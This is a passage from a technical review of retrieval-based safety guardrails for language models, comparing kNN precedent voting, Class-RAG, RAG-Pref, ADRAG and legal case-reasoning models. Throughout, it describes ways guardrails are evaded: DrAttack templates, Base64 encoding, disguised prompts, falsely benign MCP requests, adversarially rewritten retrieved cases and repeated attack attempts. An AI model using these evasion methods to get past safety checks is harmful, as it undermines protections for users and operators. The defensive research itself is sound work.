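Hidden states did far better on short texts, with an AUROC above 0.99. But when all the stored examples were short, AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.60 on passages of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Their length put these passages in a different region of the space, whatever their content. On harmful content, the average AUROC fell from 0.742 for short prompts to 0.554 for long ones. Ronchetti raised the average for long prompts to 0.828 by storing a separate set of longer examples and scoring each prompt in sections. Precedents apparently need to match new requests in form as well as subject.

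Attackers can exploit the same weakness by making a harmful request look harmless. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that classifies prompts by their embeddings and tests it on three kinds of attack. The guardrail caught all 60 prompts with meaningless text added at the end. It also caught all 100 prompts written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, when it decoded them first, but only 7% without decoding.

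Ahmed and colleagues used gradient boosting, a trained classifier, for the attack tests because it had performed best. It caught none of the 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides the pieces in a harmless-looking template. These prompts scored 0.05 on average, below the threshold of 0.25. A kNN vote on the same embeddings would start from the same misleading positions.

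Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught every DrAttack prompt without blocking any of 2,000 harmless ones. But they also report that most DrAttack scores fell between 0.019 and 0.023, below that threshold, so the two figures can't both be right. The harmless prompts were also ordinary requests. Real requests from researchers and teachers may resemble the DrAttack templates, and a threshold that low could block them. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the attack, which an operator facing a new attack can't do.

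### Training the embedding

An operator can teach the embedding model which differences matter. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with contrastive training, which moves prompts with the same safety label closer together and prompts with different labels further apart. They then grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new prompt gets the score

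p = exp(−dₕ/T) / (exp(−dₕ/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

where dₕ is the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one. This is the same as the weighted vote above, with only two voters.

Contrastive training improved the method's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. The voting rule made less difference. Qiu and Li compared the prototypes with a classifier trained on the same embeddings. Accuracy was 94.1% for the prototypes and 94.4% for the classifier on WildGuardMix, 95.2% and 95.5% on WildJailbreak, and 80.5% and 82.2% on BeaverTails. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that look like attacks, and the prototypes wrongly blocked 4.9% of the harmless prompts in its test set. So training can produce an embedding that separates harmless prompts from the attacks they resemble, at least when new prompts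 come from the same source as the training data.

Both methods did much worse on new sources. Qiu and Li trained them on one dataset and tested them on another in all 12 combinations. On average, the prototypes were 1.6 points more accurate than the classifier, but they still blocked 32.6% of harmless prompts and missed 26.1% of harmful ones. The classifier blocked 47.3% and missed 16.7%.

Another test was detecting attacks hidden across several messages. The prototypes classified 77.2% of conversations correctly when they scored each message alone, and 89.3% when they scored everything the user had written so far. The classifier flagged every conversation, harmful or not. Its threshold was set using complete prompts, so the problem may be calibration more than the classifier itself.

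Prototypes also lose much of the appeal of precedents, because each one averages many cases and leaves no particular past decision for a user to read or dispute. Retraining the embedding model changes the embedding of every stored case, which means recomputing them all and checking whether old decisions still come out the same way.

Ahmed and colleagues compared an ordinary kNN vote with six trained classifiers, all using the same untrained embeddings. With k = 5, kNN had the highest precision, 96.3%, and the lowest recall, 86.0%. The best classifier had a recall of 95.9%. kNN missed about one harmful prompt in seven, even though the threshold of 0.25 meant that two unsafe neighbours out of five were enough to block a prompt if the votes counted equally.

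### Choosing the model, k and the search method

The choice of embedding model can matter a lot at the strict thresholds that operators need, even when the models' AUROC scores are fairly similar. On the Chinese version of their first test set, Alanova and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.781 for BGE-M3 and 0.733 for multilingual-e5-large. With the FRR held to about 1%, however, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of unsafe prompts and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%.

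Thresholds don't carry over well between test sets either. With BGE-M3 and English prompts, keeping the FRR near 1% required a threshold of 0.79 on the first test set but only 0.60 on the second. A similarity of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, so the operator has to set the threshold using recent traffic.

When k is small, one mislabelled case can decide the outcome, but a large k can exceed the number of relevant cases in a small store. If the store holds only three precedents about phishing, a vote with k = 13 must include at least ten cases about something else. Weighting reduces the influence of those cases, but requiring a minimum similarity for each voting case is safer. Choosing k also requires test cases from outside the store. As Bloch points out, when the system is tested on its own stored cases, each case is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 always gets a perfect score.

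A store the size of the codebook doesn't need approximate search. Comparing one request with all 13,811 prompts takes about 14 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Approximate search becomes worthwhile with millions of cases, but it occasionally misses a neighbour, which can change a close vote. In the worked example, missing the safe case at 0.93 would turn "allow" back into "block". An operator can measure this risk by running an exact search on a sample of requests and counting how many decisions change.

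### Ruling only on enough evidence

A system should abstain when the nearest cases are irrelevant or evenly divided, because a vote would still produce a winner. It can find unfamiliar requests by averaging the distance to several neighbours, which is less sensitive to a single odd case than the distance to the closest one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* identifies traffic far from the guardrail's training data by its mean cosine distance to the k nearest examples.

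A commercial example is the casebook offered by Moderation API, a content moderation service. Moderation API's *Casebook* explains that each time a human reviewer allows or rejects something, the decision becomes a case. Automated decisions don't become cases, so the system can't turn its own mistakes into precedents.

If the exact message has come up before, the casebook repeats the earlier ruling. Otherwise, several very similar cases must agree. Moderation API's *How the casebook rules* lists the situations in which it leaves the decision to a person:

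- Nothing similar exists, or the closest matches aren't close enough.
- The close cases agree, but there are too few of them.
- The close cases contradict each other.
- The content resembles allowed cases, but one of the customer's policies has flagged it for something new.
- The content resembles rejected cases, but the reason for rejecting them no longer applies.

The last two rules address the problem of similar topics. Each case keeps its labels from the customer's policies and votes only on content with matching labels. If a user resubmits a rejected post without its scam link, the text is still very close to the rejected case, but the post no longer has the spam label, so it goes to a reviewer. This is a basic form of distinguishing, and it works only if the policies can detect the feature that matters.

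In Moderation API's *acting on responses*, the casebook gives no verdict unless agreement among the close cases is at least 0.8. A separate confidence score also reflects the amount of evidence, so two unanimous cases give less confidence than fifty do. In the worked example, the majority has at most 65% of the vote by either method, with or without the added case. A system with the 0.8 threshold would therefore send the request to a person both times, and the new safe case could not change "block" to "allow" by itself.

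Cases also lose half their weight about every 180 days, so a year-old case counts for roughly a quarter as much as a new one. Court precedents don't lose weight on a fixed schedule. The decay helps when a company's standards change gradually, but it could weaken the response to an old attack that returns after a long break.

The casebook requires more evidence to allow content that the customer's policies have flagged than to reject content they would let through. This favours safety but leads to more reviews or false refusals. When cases conflict, Moderation API's *Managing your casebook* says that reviewers can choose which ruling stands or keep both, and if they keep both, similar new content continues to go to a person. Reviewers can also list everything the casebook allowed that the normal severity check would have held back. The rules are sensible, but the documentation gives no error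 rates, so it is hard to tell how well they work.

### A cheap first filter

Chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, so a guardrail usually has to pass doubtful requests to a slower model instead of leaving them in a queue, as a social media company can with doubtful posts. Retrieval can reduce the number of requests that need the slower model. On a modest graphics processor, Ahmed and colleagues' kNN version took an average of 89 milliseconds per prompt, including the embedding, while Llama Guard 2, an older guardrail based on a language model, took 255. Logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, was faster still, at 53 milliseconds.

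*GuardrailAgent* (2026) retrieves the three known jailbreaks most similar to each prompt and flags the prompt at once if the match is close. It sends the remaining prompts to a second tool, which compares them with descriptions of known attack strategies.

The most important choice in such a design is how to handle requests without a match. The codebook filter sends them straight to the chatbot, which is risky because new jailbreaks are the requests least likely to have a close match. A first filter can safely block near-copies of known attacks, but it should allow a request without further checks only if the request closely matches precedents that people have reviewed and found safe.

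## Language models that read retrieved cases before deciding

A vote among neighbours uses only their labels and similarity scores. A retrieval-augmented classifier also takes in the text of the cases:

ŷ = F(x, D; θ)

Here ŷ is the label, x the request, D the set of retrieved cases, and θ the model's weights.

A model that reads the text of retrieved cases can consider facts that a vote can't, such as the missing bank name in the earlier phishing request. But its weights also influence the label, so it may classify all phishing emails as unsafe because of its training, whatever the retrieved cases contain. Unlike with a vote, where the store determines the outcome, the operator has to measure how much the store influences the model's decisions.

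*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates the effect of a past case's facts from that of its label. The researchers had a model approve or deny requests under written rules, with three past cases in the prompt. When they relabelled all three cases as approvals and changed nothing else, the model approved one of the requests in all six tries and gave "similar past cases" as a reason.

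Without labels, the cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial. The researchers suggest the model was comparing facts. If the past cases all involve less than two hours of play, which is within the limit, a request involving three hours stands out. A vote can't compare facts this way, but a wrong label can override the model's comparison.

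### How Class-RAG builds and uses its store

Meta's Class-RAG, from 2024, is the best-documented guardrail of this kind. Chen and colleagues tested it on prompts for image generators. They built the store from CoPro, a dataset with 61,128 labelled training prompts, each linked to a concept:

1. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters of similar embeddings and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster.
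2. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. This produced a library of 3,484 safe cases and another of 3,566 unsafe ones, together about 12% of the training set.
3. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote an explanation of up to 50 words for each case.

Clustering keeps the store small and varied, but it can remove rare cases. When Chen and colleagues later built a second store, they discarded every cluster with only one example. An operator who did this with real traffic could lose the first known example of a new attack.

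When a new prompt arrives, Class-RAG embeds it and retrieves the two nearest cases from each library. It then gives the prompt and the four cases, with their labels and explanations, to a version of Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The model outputs one token, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score.

For each training prompt, Llama-3-70B received the correct label and the four retrieved cases, and wrote a short justification that cited some of them. Fine-tuning took less than 3.5 GPU hours and taught the smaller model to output the label first, then the citation and the reasoning. In use, the model stops after the label to save time, so live decisions come without citations.

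Some of the stored material is poor. For one of the paper's example prompts, about a surgeon guiding a scalpel, the nearest unsafe case is "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery", and the nearest safe case is "the surgeon's confident hand maneuvers the scalpel, conducting precise surgery". No sensible policy would label these two cases differently. The dataset labels the prompt itself "unsafe". In another example, the explanation stored with an unsafe case is an error message, "fail to query metagen". Llama-3-70B received the label first and then had to justify it, unlike the model in Yang and colleagues' image guardrail.

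### Where Class-RAG's gains came from

The table compares Class-RAG with the same Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on CoPro without retrieved cases. The scores are AUPRC, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The averages cover the original prompts and eight altered versions, with changes such as typos, split words and inserted punctuation.

| Test set | Plain model | Class-RAG, original store | Class-RAG, 1,691 cases added |
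|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro, original prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| CoPro, average | 0.908 | 0.938 | – |
| I2P++, original prompts | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, average | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, original prompts | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, average | 0.803 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Both models score 1.000 on CoPro's own test prompts, so retrieval cannot improve the score. Given labels like those on the surgeon prompts, a perfect score probably means that both models have learned the dataset's labeling patterns.

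Retrieval helped somewhat when Chen and colleagues disguised the prompts. The biggest gain was on prompts with letters swapped for similar-looking characters, where the score rose from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second CoPro test set, from outside the training distribution, the average gain was only 0.005, and the plain model did better on merged and split words. Class-RAG did worse with embeddings from Meta's older moderation model, averaging 0.912 on the first set, barely above the plain model, and falling below it on the second.

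The largest gain was on I2P++, where adding 1,691 cases raised the score from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining. This is the paper's strongest evidence for quick updates, but two details make it less impressive.

First, 0.229 is a low starting point because the original cases lowered the model's score. With no cases in the prompt, the same Class-RAG model scored 0.377. In one example of how this can happen, the prompt describes a clock tower, with stray spaces inserted in the words, but the four retrieved cases are about an old storyteller, an "old fart" with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. Class-RAG sets no minimum similarity for retrieved cases, so it always retrieves two unsafe ones, even when the store contains nothing relevant.

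Second, the added cases came from the same sources as the test prompts. Chen and colleagues split each of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion in two, built the new cases from one part and tested on the other. I2P++ also combines unsafe prompts from one collection with photo captions from another, and the researchers assumed all the captions were safe. The captions presumably differ from the prompts in style, so a few stored examples of each may be enough to tell them apart. An operator facing a new jailbreak can't rely on such a difference.

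The effect of store size fits this explanation. Adding 212 cases raised the average on I2P++ from 0.235 to 0.501, which is 60% of the gain from adding all 1,691. The average was 0.554 with 425 cases and 0.577 with 850. On Unsafe Diffusion, where the model already did well, the first 212 cases raised the average from 0.914 to 0.959, and the rest raised it to 0.974.

Putting more cases in the prompt also helped, with diminishing returns. With the full store, the average I2P++ score was 0.303 with no cases, 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. But adding cases did not make up for failed retrieval. With punctuation scattered through the prompts, the score with eight cases was only 0.354.

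Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) obtained a less favourable result in *CARO*. They compared several methods on a Chinese moderation dataset with many ambiguous posts, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained model had an average F1 of 64.3, their version of Class-RAG 75.5, and ordinary fine-tuning without retrieval 84.2. They were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Class-RAG as carefully as Meta did. Still, an operator with thousands of labelled examples from the right source may well get better accuracy by training on them than by retrieving them.

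### What happens when every label is wrong

Chen and colleagues also tested how closely the model follows its cases. They reversed every label in the original store, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test again. A plain majority vote with an odd number of neighbours would have reversed every decision, because it relies only on the neighbours' labels.

| True label | Test prompts | Decisions that flipped | Share |
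|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142, from safe to unsafe | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115, from unsafe to safe | 12.29% |

The model almost always followed the false labels when they favored blocking, but usually ignored them when they favored allowing. The labels were equally wrong in both directions, so the retrieved cases can't explain the difference. Something in the model's weights must have kept the unsafe prompts blocked.

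Chen and colleagues attribute this to Meta's safety training of Llama 3, which they believe left the model with a memory of unsafe content. Fine-tuning on CoPro could have had the same effect, because the model learned from tens of thousands of prompts with their true labels. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, Class-RAG seems to block a prompt if either the retrieved cases or the model's weights indicate that it is unsafe.

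An operator can therefore expect adding an unsafe case to change decisions much more reliably than adding a safe one. Suppose Class-RAG wrongly blocks examples of phishing emails for staff training. Removing a badly chosen unsafe case should help if that case caused the error, but if the cause is in the model's weights, storing the staff-training example as "allowed" may change nothing. The test may exaggerate this problem because it used prompts the model had classified with near-perfect accuracy, whereas corrections usually concern borderline requests, where the weights may have less influence. The explanations might also have made the safe cases more persuasive.

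The exact percentages are dated, since Llama 3 came out in 2024, but later tests on small open models also found that training limits what a prompt can change. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight such models examples with reversed labels. On hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B was right 66.8% of the time with eight correctly labelled examples and 53.7% with eight reversed ones. A model that fully adopted the reversed labels would have dropped to about 33%. The reversed examples mostly made the model less reliable in both directions. Krishna Kumar chose the examples at random, and his models had no special training in using examples. This may be why none followed the false labels as closely as Class-RAG did on safe prompts.

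Training a model for safety work can make it less responsive to the policy or cases it is given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke one or more rules in a policy and deleted only those rules, which made the conversations acceptable. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" for 64% of these conversations, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to enforce custom policies, did so for only 36%.

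### Why the model needs cases from both sides

Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe cases, even if the four nearest are all unsafe. This discards some information, since a request whose nearest cases are all unsafe is more likely to be unsafe. But a model can repeat a label if every example in its prompt has that label.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested how the labels on examples affect a model's decisions. The models had to decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat after seeing eight labelled examples in the prompt. When all eight were labelled "cat", six small models with no instruction training recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with between 51% and 86% when the labels were balanced. A single opposing example made a large difference for Qwen3-8B, which recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat" and none when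 all eight were. Models with instruction training also showed the effect when they received the examples as plain text, though putting the examples in the model's chat format reduced it in one of them. A classifier fine-tuned on mixed cases may be less prone to the effect.

RAG-Pref gives opposing examples to the AI model that carries out the request and uses no separate guardrail. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) studies AI agents that can read and change files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A request to add a login key to a settings file contains no alarming words, but it could give an outsider access to the computer. Halloran calls such requests falsely benign attacks.

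RAG-Pref keeps one collection of good responses and one of bad responses. For an attack, the good response is a refusal, and the bad one is the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the good response is the right tool call, and the bad one is a wrong tool call. The system embeds the new request, finds the k closest responses in each collection, and adds them to the agent's instructions as behaviour to follow or avoid. Unlike Class-RAG, it compares the new request with stored responses, not with the requests that led to them.

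Halloran built 1,150 attacks from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and kept 115 for testing. The table shows the average share of attacks that each model refused. The training method in the middle column, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts a model's weights to favour good responses over bad ones.

| Model | Unmodified | After DPO | With RAG-Pref | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
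| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 63% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 64% | 68% |

Given the same examples, RAG-Pref did much better than DPO on four of the five models. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which may be too weak to make good use of examples in its prompt. Ordinary retrieval, which leaves out the contrasting bad responses, did far worse than RAG-Pref and even lowered refusals for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek models.

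Halloran also offers a mathematical explanation. Let X be the request, Y the model's output, W the good responses and L the bad ones. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the chain rule gives

I(Y; W, L | X) = I(Y; W | X) + I(Y; L | X, W)

The last term can't be negative, so adding bad responses never reduces the information. Halloran proves that this term is greater than zero by assuming that the bad responses affect what the model writes, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The formula also concerns information about the model's output, so it would still hold if the bad responses made the output worse. The refusal rates are much better evidence that the contrast helps.

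The 115 test requests were all attacks, so the FRR on similar harmless requests is unknown. An agent that refused every request to edit a settings file would still score well on this test. Halloran found that RAG-Pref improved scores on two general chat benchmarks, but these don't test whether an agent still performs ordinary file operations.

The other gap is that Halloran's table reports only averages over ten answers per attack. *MCP Safety Training* (2025), an earlier paper on RAG-Pref, warns that such averages can greatly overstate security, because an attacker can try again. If Llama-3.1-8B had an independent 95% chance of refusing each attempt, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once about 40% of the time.

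### Apple's training on misleading cases

A music app may receive a request for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'". A classifier could mistake this for a sign of self-harm if it has no information that the phrase is a song title. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* to introduce ADRAG, a guardrail they built at Apple. A stored case about the song can identify the phrase as a title.

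Retrieval can also mislead. The harmless sentence "I don't like the black color" may retrieve a racist remark with similar wording. In 71% of the pairs Apple examined on Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, the request and the retrieved case had opposite labels, even though Apple kept only cases with a similarity of at least 0.85.

Guo and colleagues therefore trained ADRAG to give the right answer even when the retrieved cases were bad. They produced bad cases in four ways:

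- A language model without safety training rewrote retrieved cases to mislead the guardrail. It earned a reward when the guardrail was wrong, and a larger one when the guardrail was confidently wrong.
- Other embedding models and similarity measures retrieved different cases.
- A lower similarity threshold let in loosely related cases.
- Random edits changed letters and word order in the requests and cases.

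The training loss, which the model learns to minimise, is

L = L_clean + λ L_misleading

Both terms penalise the model for missing the true label, the first with ordinary cases in the prompt and the second with misleading ones. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

Apple used distillation to transfer the behaviour of a "teacher" model with 395 million parameters to a "student" with 149 million. It trained the teacher alone at first, then trained both models together, and finally froze the teacher while continuing to train the student on its output. Across ten benchmarks, the distilled student had an average F1 of 0.821, close to the teacher's 0.831. A model of the student's size trained directly reached only 0.792, even after six times as many attempts to find good settings.

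The next table shows simple averages over the eight benchmarks that Apple classed as outside the training distribution. The time is the 99th percentile, so 99% of requests took no longer than this. For ADRAG, looking up the cases adds up to 1.85 milliseconds, also at the 99th percentile.

| Guardrail | Parameters | Average F1 | Model time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, no retrieved cases | 395 million | 0.842 | 4.43 ms |
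| ADRAG teacher | 395 million | 0.861 | 4.43 ms |
| ADRAG student | 149 million | 0.849 | 3.07 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.862 | 50.55 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.775 | 50.70 ms |

The student nearly matches WildGuard at a fraction of its size, and the whole system responds in under 6 milliseconds at 300 requests per second. Retrieval explains only part of this performance. A model of the teacher's size without retrieved cases scored just 0.019 below the teacher and 0.007 below the student, so most of the advantage over Llama Guard 3 comes from a well-trained small classifier. The stored cases came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the "outside" benchmarks were not entirely new to the system.

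In a separate experiment with models trained only on the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak, training on misleading cases raised average F1 more than adding ordinary retrieval did. Average F1 over six datasets was 0.557 without retrieval, 0.563 with ordinary retrieval, and 0.600 with retrieval and training on misleading cases. On Dynahate, ordinary retrieval lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471, and the extra training raised it to 0.516.

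This comparison also changed how many requests had any cases, because the ordinary version used a similarity threshold of 0.85 and the version with extra training used 0.6. On WildJailbreak, only 0.54% of requests had a case above the higher threshold, while 98.87% had one above the lower. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more cases. Guo and colleagues would answer that the extra training made the lower threshold usable.

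This kind of training makes the model more robust to misleading cases, but it may also make the model harder to update, which Apple didn't measure. The misleading cases teach the model to give the original label even when the cases contradict it. When a moderator corrects a mistake, the new case also contradicts what the model learned, so if the model can't distinguish a correction from a misleading case, it may disregard the correction too. Running a flipped-label test like Meta's before and after the extra training would show how much influence the stored cases had lost.

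An operator can instead check the cases before the model reads them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* tests a check in which a model decides each retrieved case again from its facts. This could expose wrong labels, but it would also flag correct decisions that the model disagrees with, which are the cases an operator most needs to keep.

ADRAG's store has some protection against bad labels. A new case based on user reports or staff review enters only if a minimum number of people and grading models have labelled it and all of them agree. The store also accepts requests that a language model invents to illustrate a policy. Each entry records its source, time and a confidence score. Requiring unanimous labels keeps out many errors, but it also excludes contested cases, so the store may contain few cases that help with borderline requests.

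### From similar cases to a rule

Lawyers often derive a rule from a series of similar judgments and then apply it to a new case. Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, a method presented at that year's ACL conference on computational linguistics, train a model to do something similar. Training has three stages:

1. The system retrieves the most similar labelled posts for each training post, up to 32, and a model writes an analysis that compares them. Fine-tuning on these analyses teaches the model to produce comparisons of its own.
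2. The fine-tuned model invents similar cases for each training post. A second model, QwQ-32B, looks for what they have in common with the post and writes a rule.
3. A second round of fine-tuning teaches the first model to write a rule, an analogy and its reasoning before giving a verdict.

In the paper's example, a post argues that discriminating against people with low exam scores isn't really discrimination. A model that reasons step by step allows the post because it finds no insult or threat, but CHAIRO blocks it after comparing it with the claim "low score equals low ability".

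CHAIRO had an average F1 of 89.2 on the Chinese dataset that Wu and colleagues used, compared with 83.9 for fine-tuning on reasoning without rules and 84.7 for fine-tuning with rules derived from single posts. When Lu, Mou and Wu replaced the similar posts in the first stage with random ones, F1 fell to 86.9, so relevant cases helped during training.

The rules seem to add less than the analogies. Skipping the second round of fine-tuning, which teaches the model to use rules, lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues' CARO, an earlier method by the same group, trains a model to draw analogies without writing rules. It reached 88.8 on the same dataset with the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

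Rules might still be worth having if they make decisions easier to understand. Three experienced moderators compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred CHAIRO's to those derived from single posts in 85% of cases. Giving CHAIRO's rules to another model also raised its F1 to 88.7, compared with 75.1 for the single-post rules. But the rule in the exam-score example, that the post "indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group", is a verdict on that post and can't be applied to others. If many of the rules are like this, the second model may have done well because the rules contained the answer.

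The more basic difference from case law is that neither CHAIRO nor CARO consults a store of cases after training. Wu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an invented analogy can fit the post better than anything in a fixed collection. In one of their examples, retrieval found only loosely related remarks about Asia and Africa for a post that stereotyped Africa, while CARO produced blunt stereotypes that made the problem obvious. But an invented case has no date, source or reviewer, and nobody decided it. A user can't appeal against it, and the operator has to fine-tune the model again to correct it, because there is no record for a moderator to change.

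Lu, Mou and Wu also tested a version that uses real cases. For each new post, it retrieved similar posts, had a separate model derive a rule from them, and then classified the new post. Its F1 was 86.9, 2.3 points below the full method's. Using real cases may be worth that loss for an operator who needs decisions that others can check.

### Cost and delay compared with a vote

Every method that uses a store has to embed the request and search for similar cases. A kNN vote then needs only a little arithmetic, while the other methods have to run a model.

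| Method | Work after retrieval | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| kNN vote | Adding up k labels | Almost nothing |
| ADRAG | One pass through a model with 149 million parameters | About 3 ms |
| Class-RAG | One pass through a model with 8 billion parameters, with four cases in the prompt | No figure |
| RAG-Pref | The agent's usual response, with a longer prompt | 29% more running time |
| CARO | No retrieval, but the model writes out its analogies | 333 extra tokens per decision |

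ADRAG shows that reading cases doesn't have to be slow. Class-RAG probably takes considerably longer, since Apple measured about 50 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, a model of similar size. Class-RAG's four cases and their explanations can also add more than 200 words to each prompt. Writing out the reasoning takes the most time, because a language model produces its output one token at a time. Li and colleagues replaced the written reasoning in their policy-reading guardrail with ten internal steps. This made it about 11 times faster than a comparable model that reasons in words, but nobody can read those steps.

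Updating a store takes less time than retraining a model. In Halloran's test on the 14-billion-parameter model, preparing the store took about six seconds, while DPO took 13.3 hours. However, retrieval slows each request because it makes the prompts longer, which raised the time for the whole test from 1.4 to 1.8 hours.

An operator who wants better accuracy from a system like Class-RAG can store more cases or put more of them in each prompt. Chen and colleagues' results favour storing more. Increasing the number of added cases from 850 to 1,691 raised the I2P++ average by 0.100 and left the prompts about the same length, while increasing the cases per prompt from four to eight raised it by 0.044 and doubled the case text the model had to process for every request.

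## How strongly a past case binds the next decision

A plain kNN vote counts every retrieved case, even one that differs from the new request in the only way that matters. A language model that reads the cases can disregard them, as Class-RAG usually did when retrieved cases wrongly labelled "safe" favoured allowing a harmful prompt. Judges, by contrast, usually have to follow a binding precedent unless they can distinguish it. Researchers in AI and law have written exact rules for when a precedent applies, and a guardrail could use them.

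### Cases as lists of factors

Much of this research uses American trade-secret law, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential information. HYPO, an early program for arguing about such disputes, described them along "dimensions" that favour one side or the other. Its successor, CATO, simplified these into factors, typical facts that each favour one side. For example, "the plaintiff took security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "the product can be reverse-engineered" favours the defendant. CATO has thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021).

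A lawyer argues from a precedent by pointing to the favourable factors it shares with the new case. The opponent distinguishes the precedent by pointing to a favourable factor that the new case lacks, or to an unfavourable one that only the new case has. The philosopher John Horty turned this style of argument into a theory of when past cases force an outcome in a new one. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theory's two main versions, the result model and the reason model.

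For a guardrail, the two sides are blocking and allowing. Let B be the set of factors in a request that favour blocking it, and A the set that favour allowing it. The two phishing precedents then look like this:

- Bank case (blocked): B = {phishing, ready to send, real target}, A = {}
- Training case (allowed): B = {phishing}, A = {staff training, warning notes}

### When a precedent forces the outcome

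In the result model, a blocked precedent (B₁, A₁) forces the system to block a new request (B₂, A₂) when

B₁ ⊆ B₂ and A₂ ⊆ A₁

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The new request must have every factor for blocking that the precedent had, and no factor for allowing that the precedent lacked. For an allowed precedent, A and B swap places. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, meaning that the conclusion holds even more strongly in the new case.

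Suppose a user asks for a ready-to-send phishing email aimed at a real bank's customers, along with a fake login page. This request has all three of the bank case's factors for blocking, plus a fourth, and no factors for allowing it. The bank case therefore requires the system to block it.

Another user asks for the same email without the login page and says it is for staff training. The bank case had no stated training purpose, so a moderator can distinguish it. The training case doesn't force the moderator to allow the request, because the new request has no warning notes and has two extra factors for blocking. The moderator can therefore decide either way, and the decision becomes a precedent for later requests.

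The original request, "Write me a sample phishing email", has one factor for blocking and none for allowing, and neither precedent settles it. A kNN vote would still return a decision, but the result model shows that the stored cases don't determine one, so the system should turn to a written policy or a person.

A single precedent decides few cases in this model. With thirteen factors on each side, as in CATO, there are 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, if every combination is possible. A blocked precedent with *b* factors for blocking and *a* factors for allowing determines the decision for 2¹³⁻ᵇ × 2ᵃ of them. That is 2,048 combinations with three factors for blocking and one for allowing, and 32,768 with one for blocking and three for allowing, which is still only 0.05% of the total. The practical share would be higher because real requests cluster around common combinations. By this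 formula, the most useful precedents are those in which a few factors prevailed over many on the other side.

### Why the recorded reason matters

The reason model adds the decider's stated reason, R, the set of factors the decider considered sufficient for the outcome. The first condition becomes R₁ ⊆ B₂, and the second stays the same. If R₁ leaves out some of the precedent's factors for blocking, the precedent covers more new requests, because a request needs to share only the factors in R₁.

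The strict model is stronger because it also drops the second condition. The precedent then applies whenever its reason is present, whatever the new request has in its favour.

Suppose the moderators recorded that they blocked the bank case because it was phishing with a real target. The table shows what the bank case would require under each model.

| New request | Result model | Reason model | Strict model |
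|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-send phishing email for a real bank's customers, with a fake login page | Block | Block | Block |
| Rough draft of a phishing email for a real bank's customers | Open | Block | Block |
| Ready-to-send phishing email for a real bank's customers, for staff training | Open | Open | Block |
| Sample phishing email | Open | Open | Open |

If the recorded reason were only "phishing", the reason model would also block the last request. That reason would still be compatible with the training case, because the bank case had no factors in favor of allowing the request, so its outcome didn't establish that "phishing" outweighs any such factor. Under the strict model, the same reason would contradict the training case, since it would ban every phishing email.

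The reason model needs a recorded reason for each past decision, so it can't be applied to a store that keeps only labels. When a language model writes the reasons, as in Yang and colleagues' image guardrail, its wording would determine how many later requests each case controls. An operator who wants binding precedents should therefore have a person check the recorded reason as carefully as the label.

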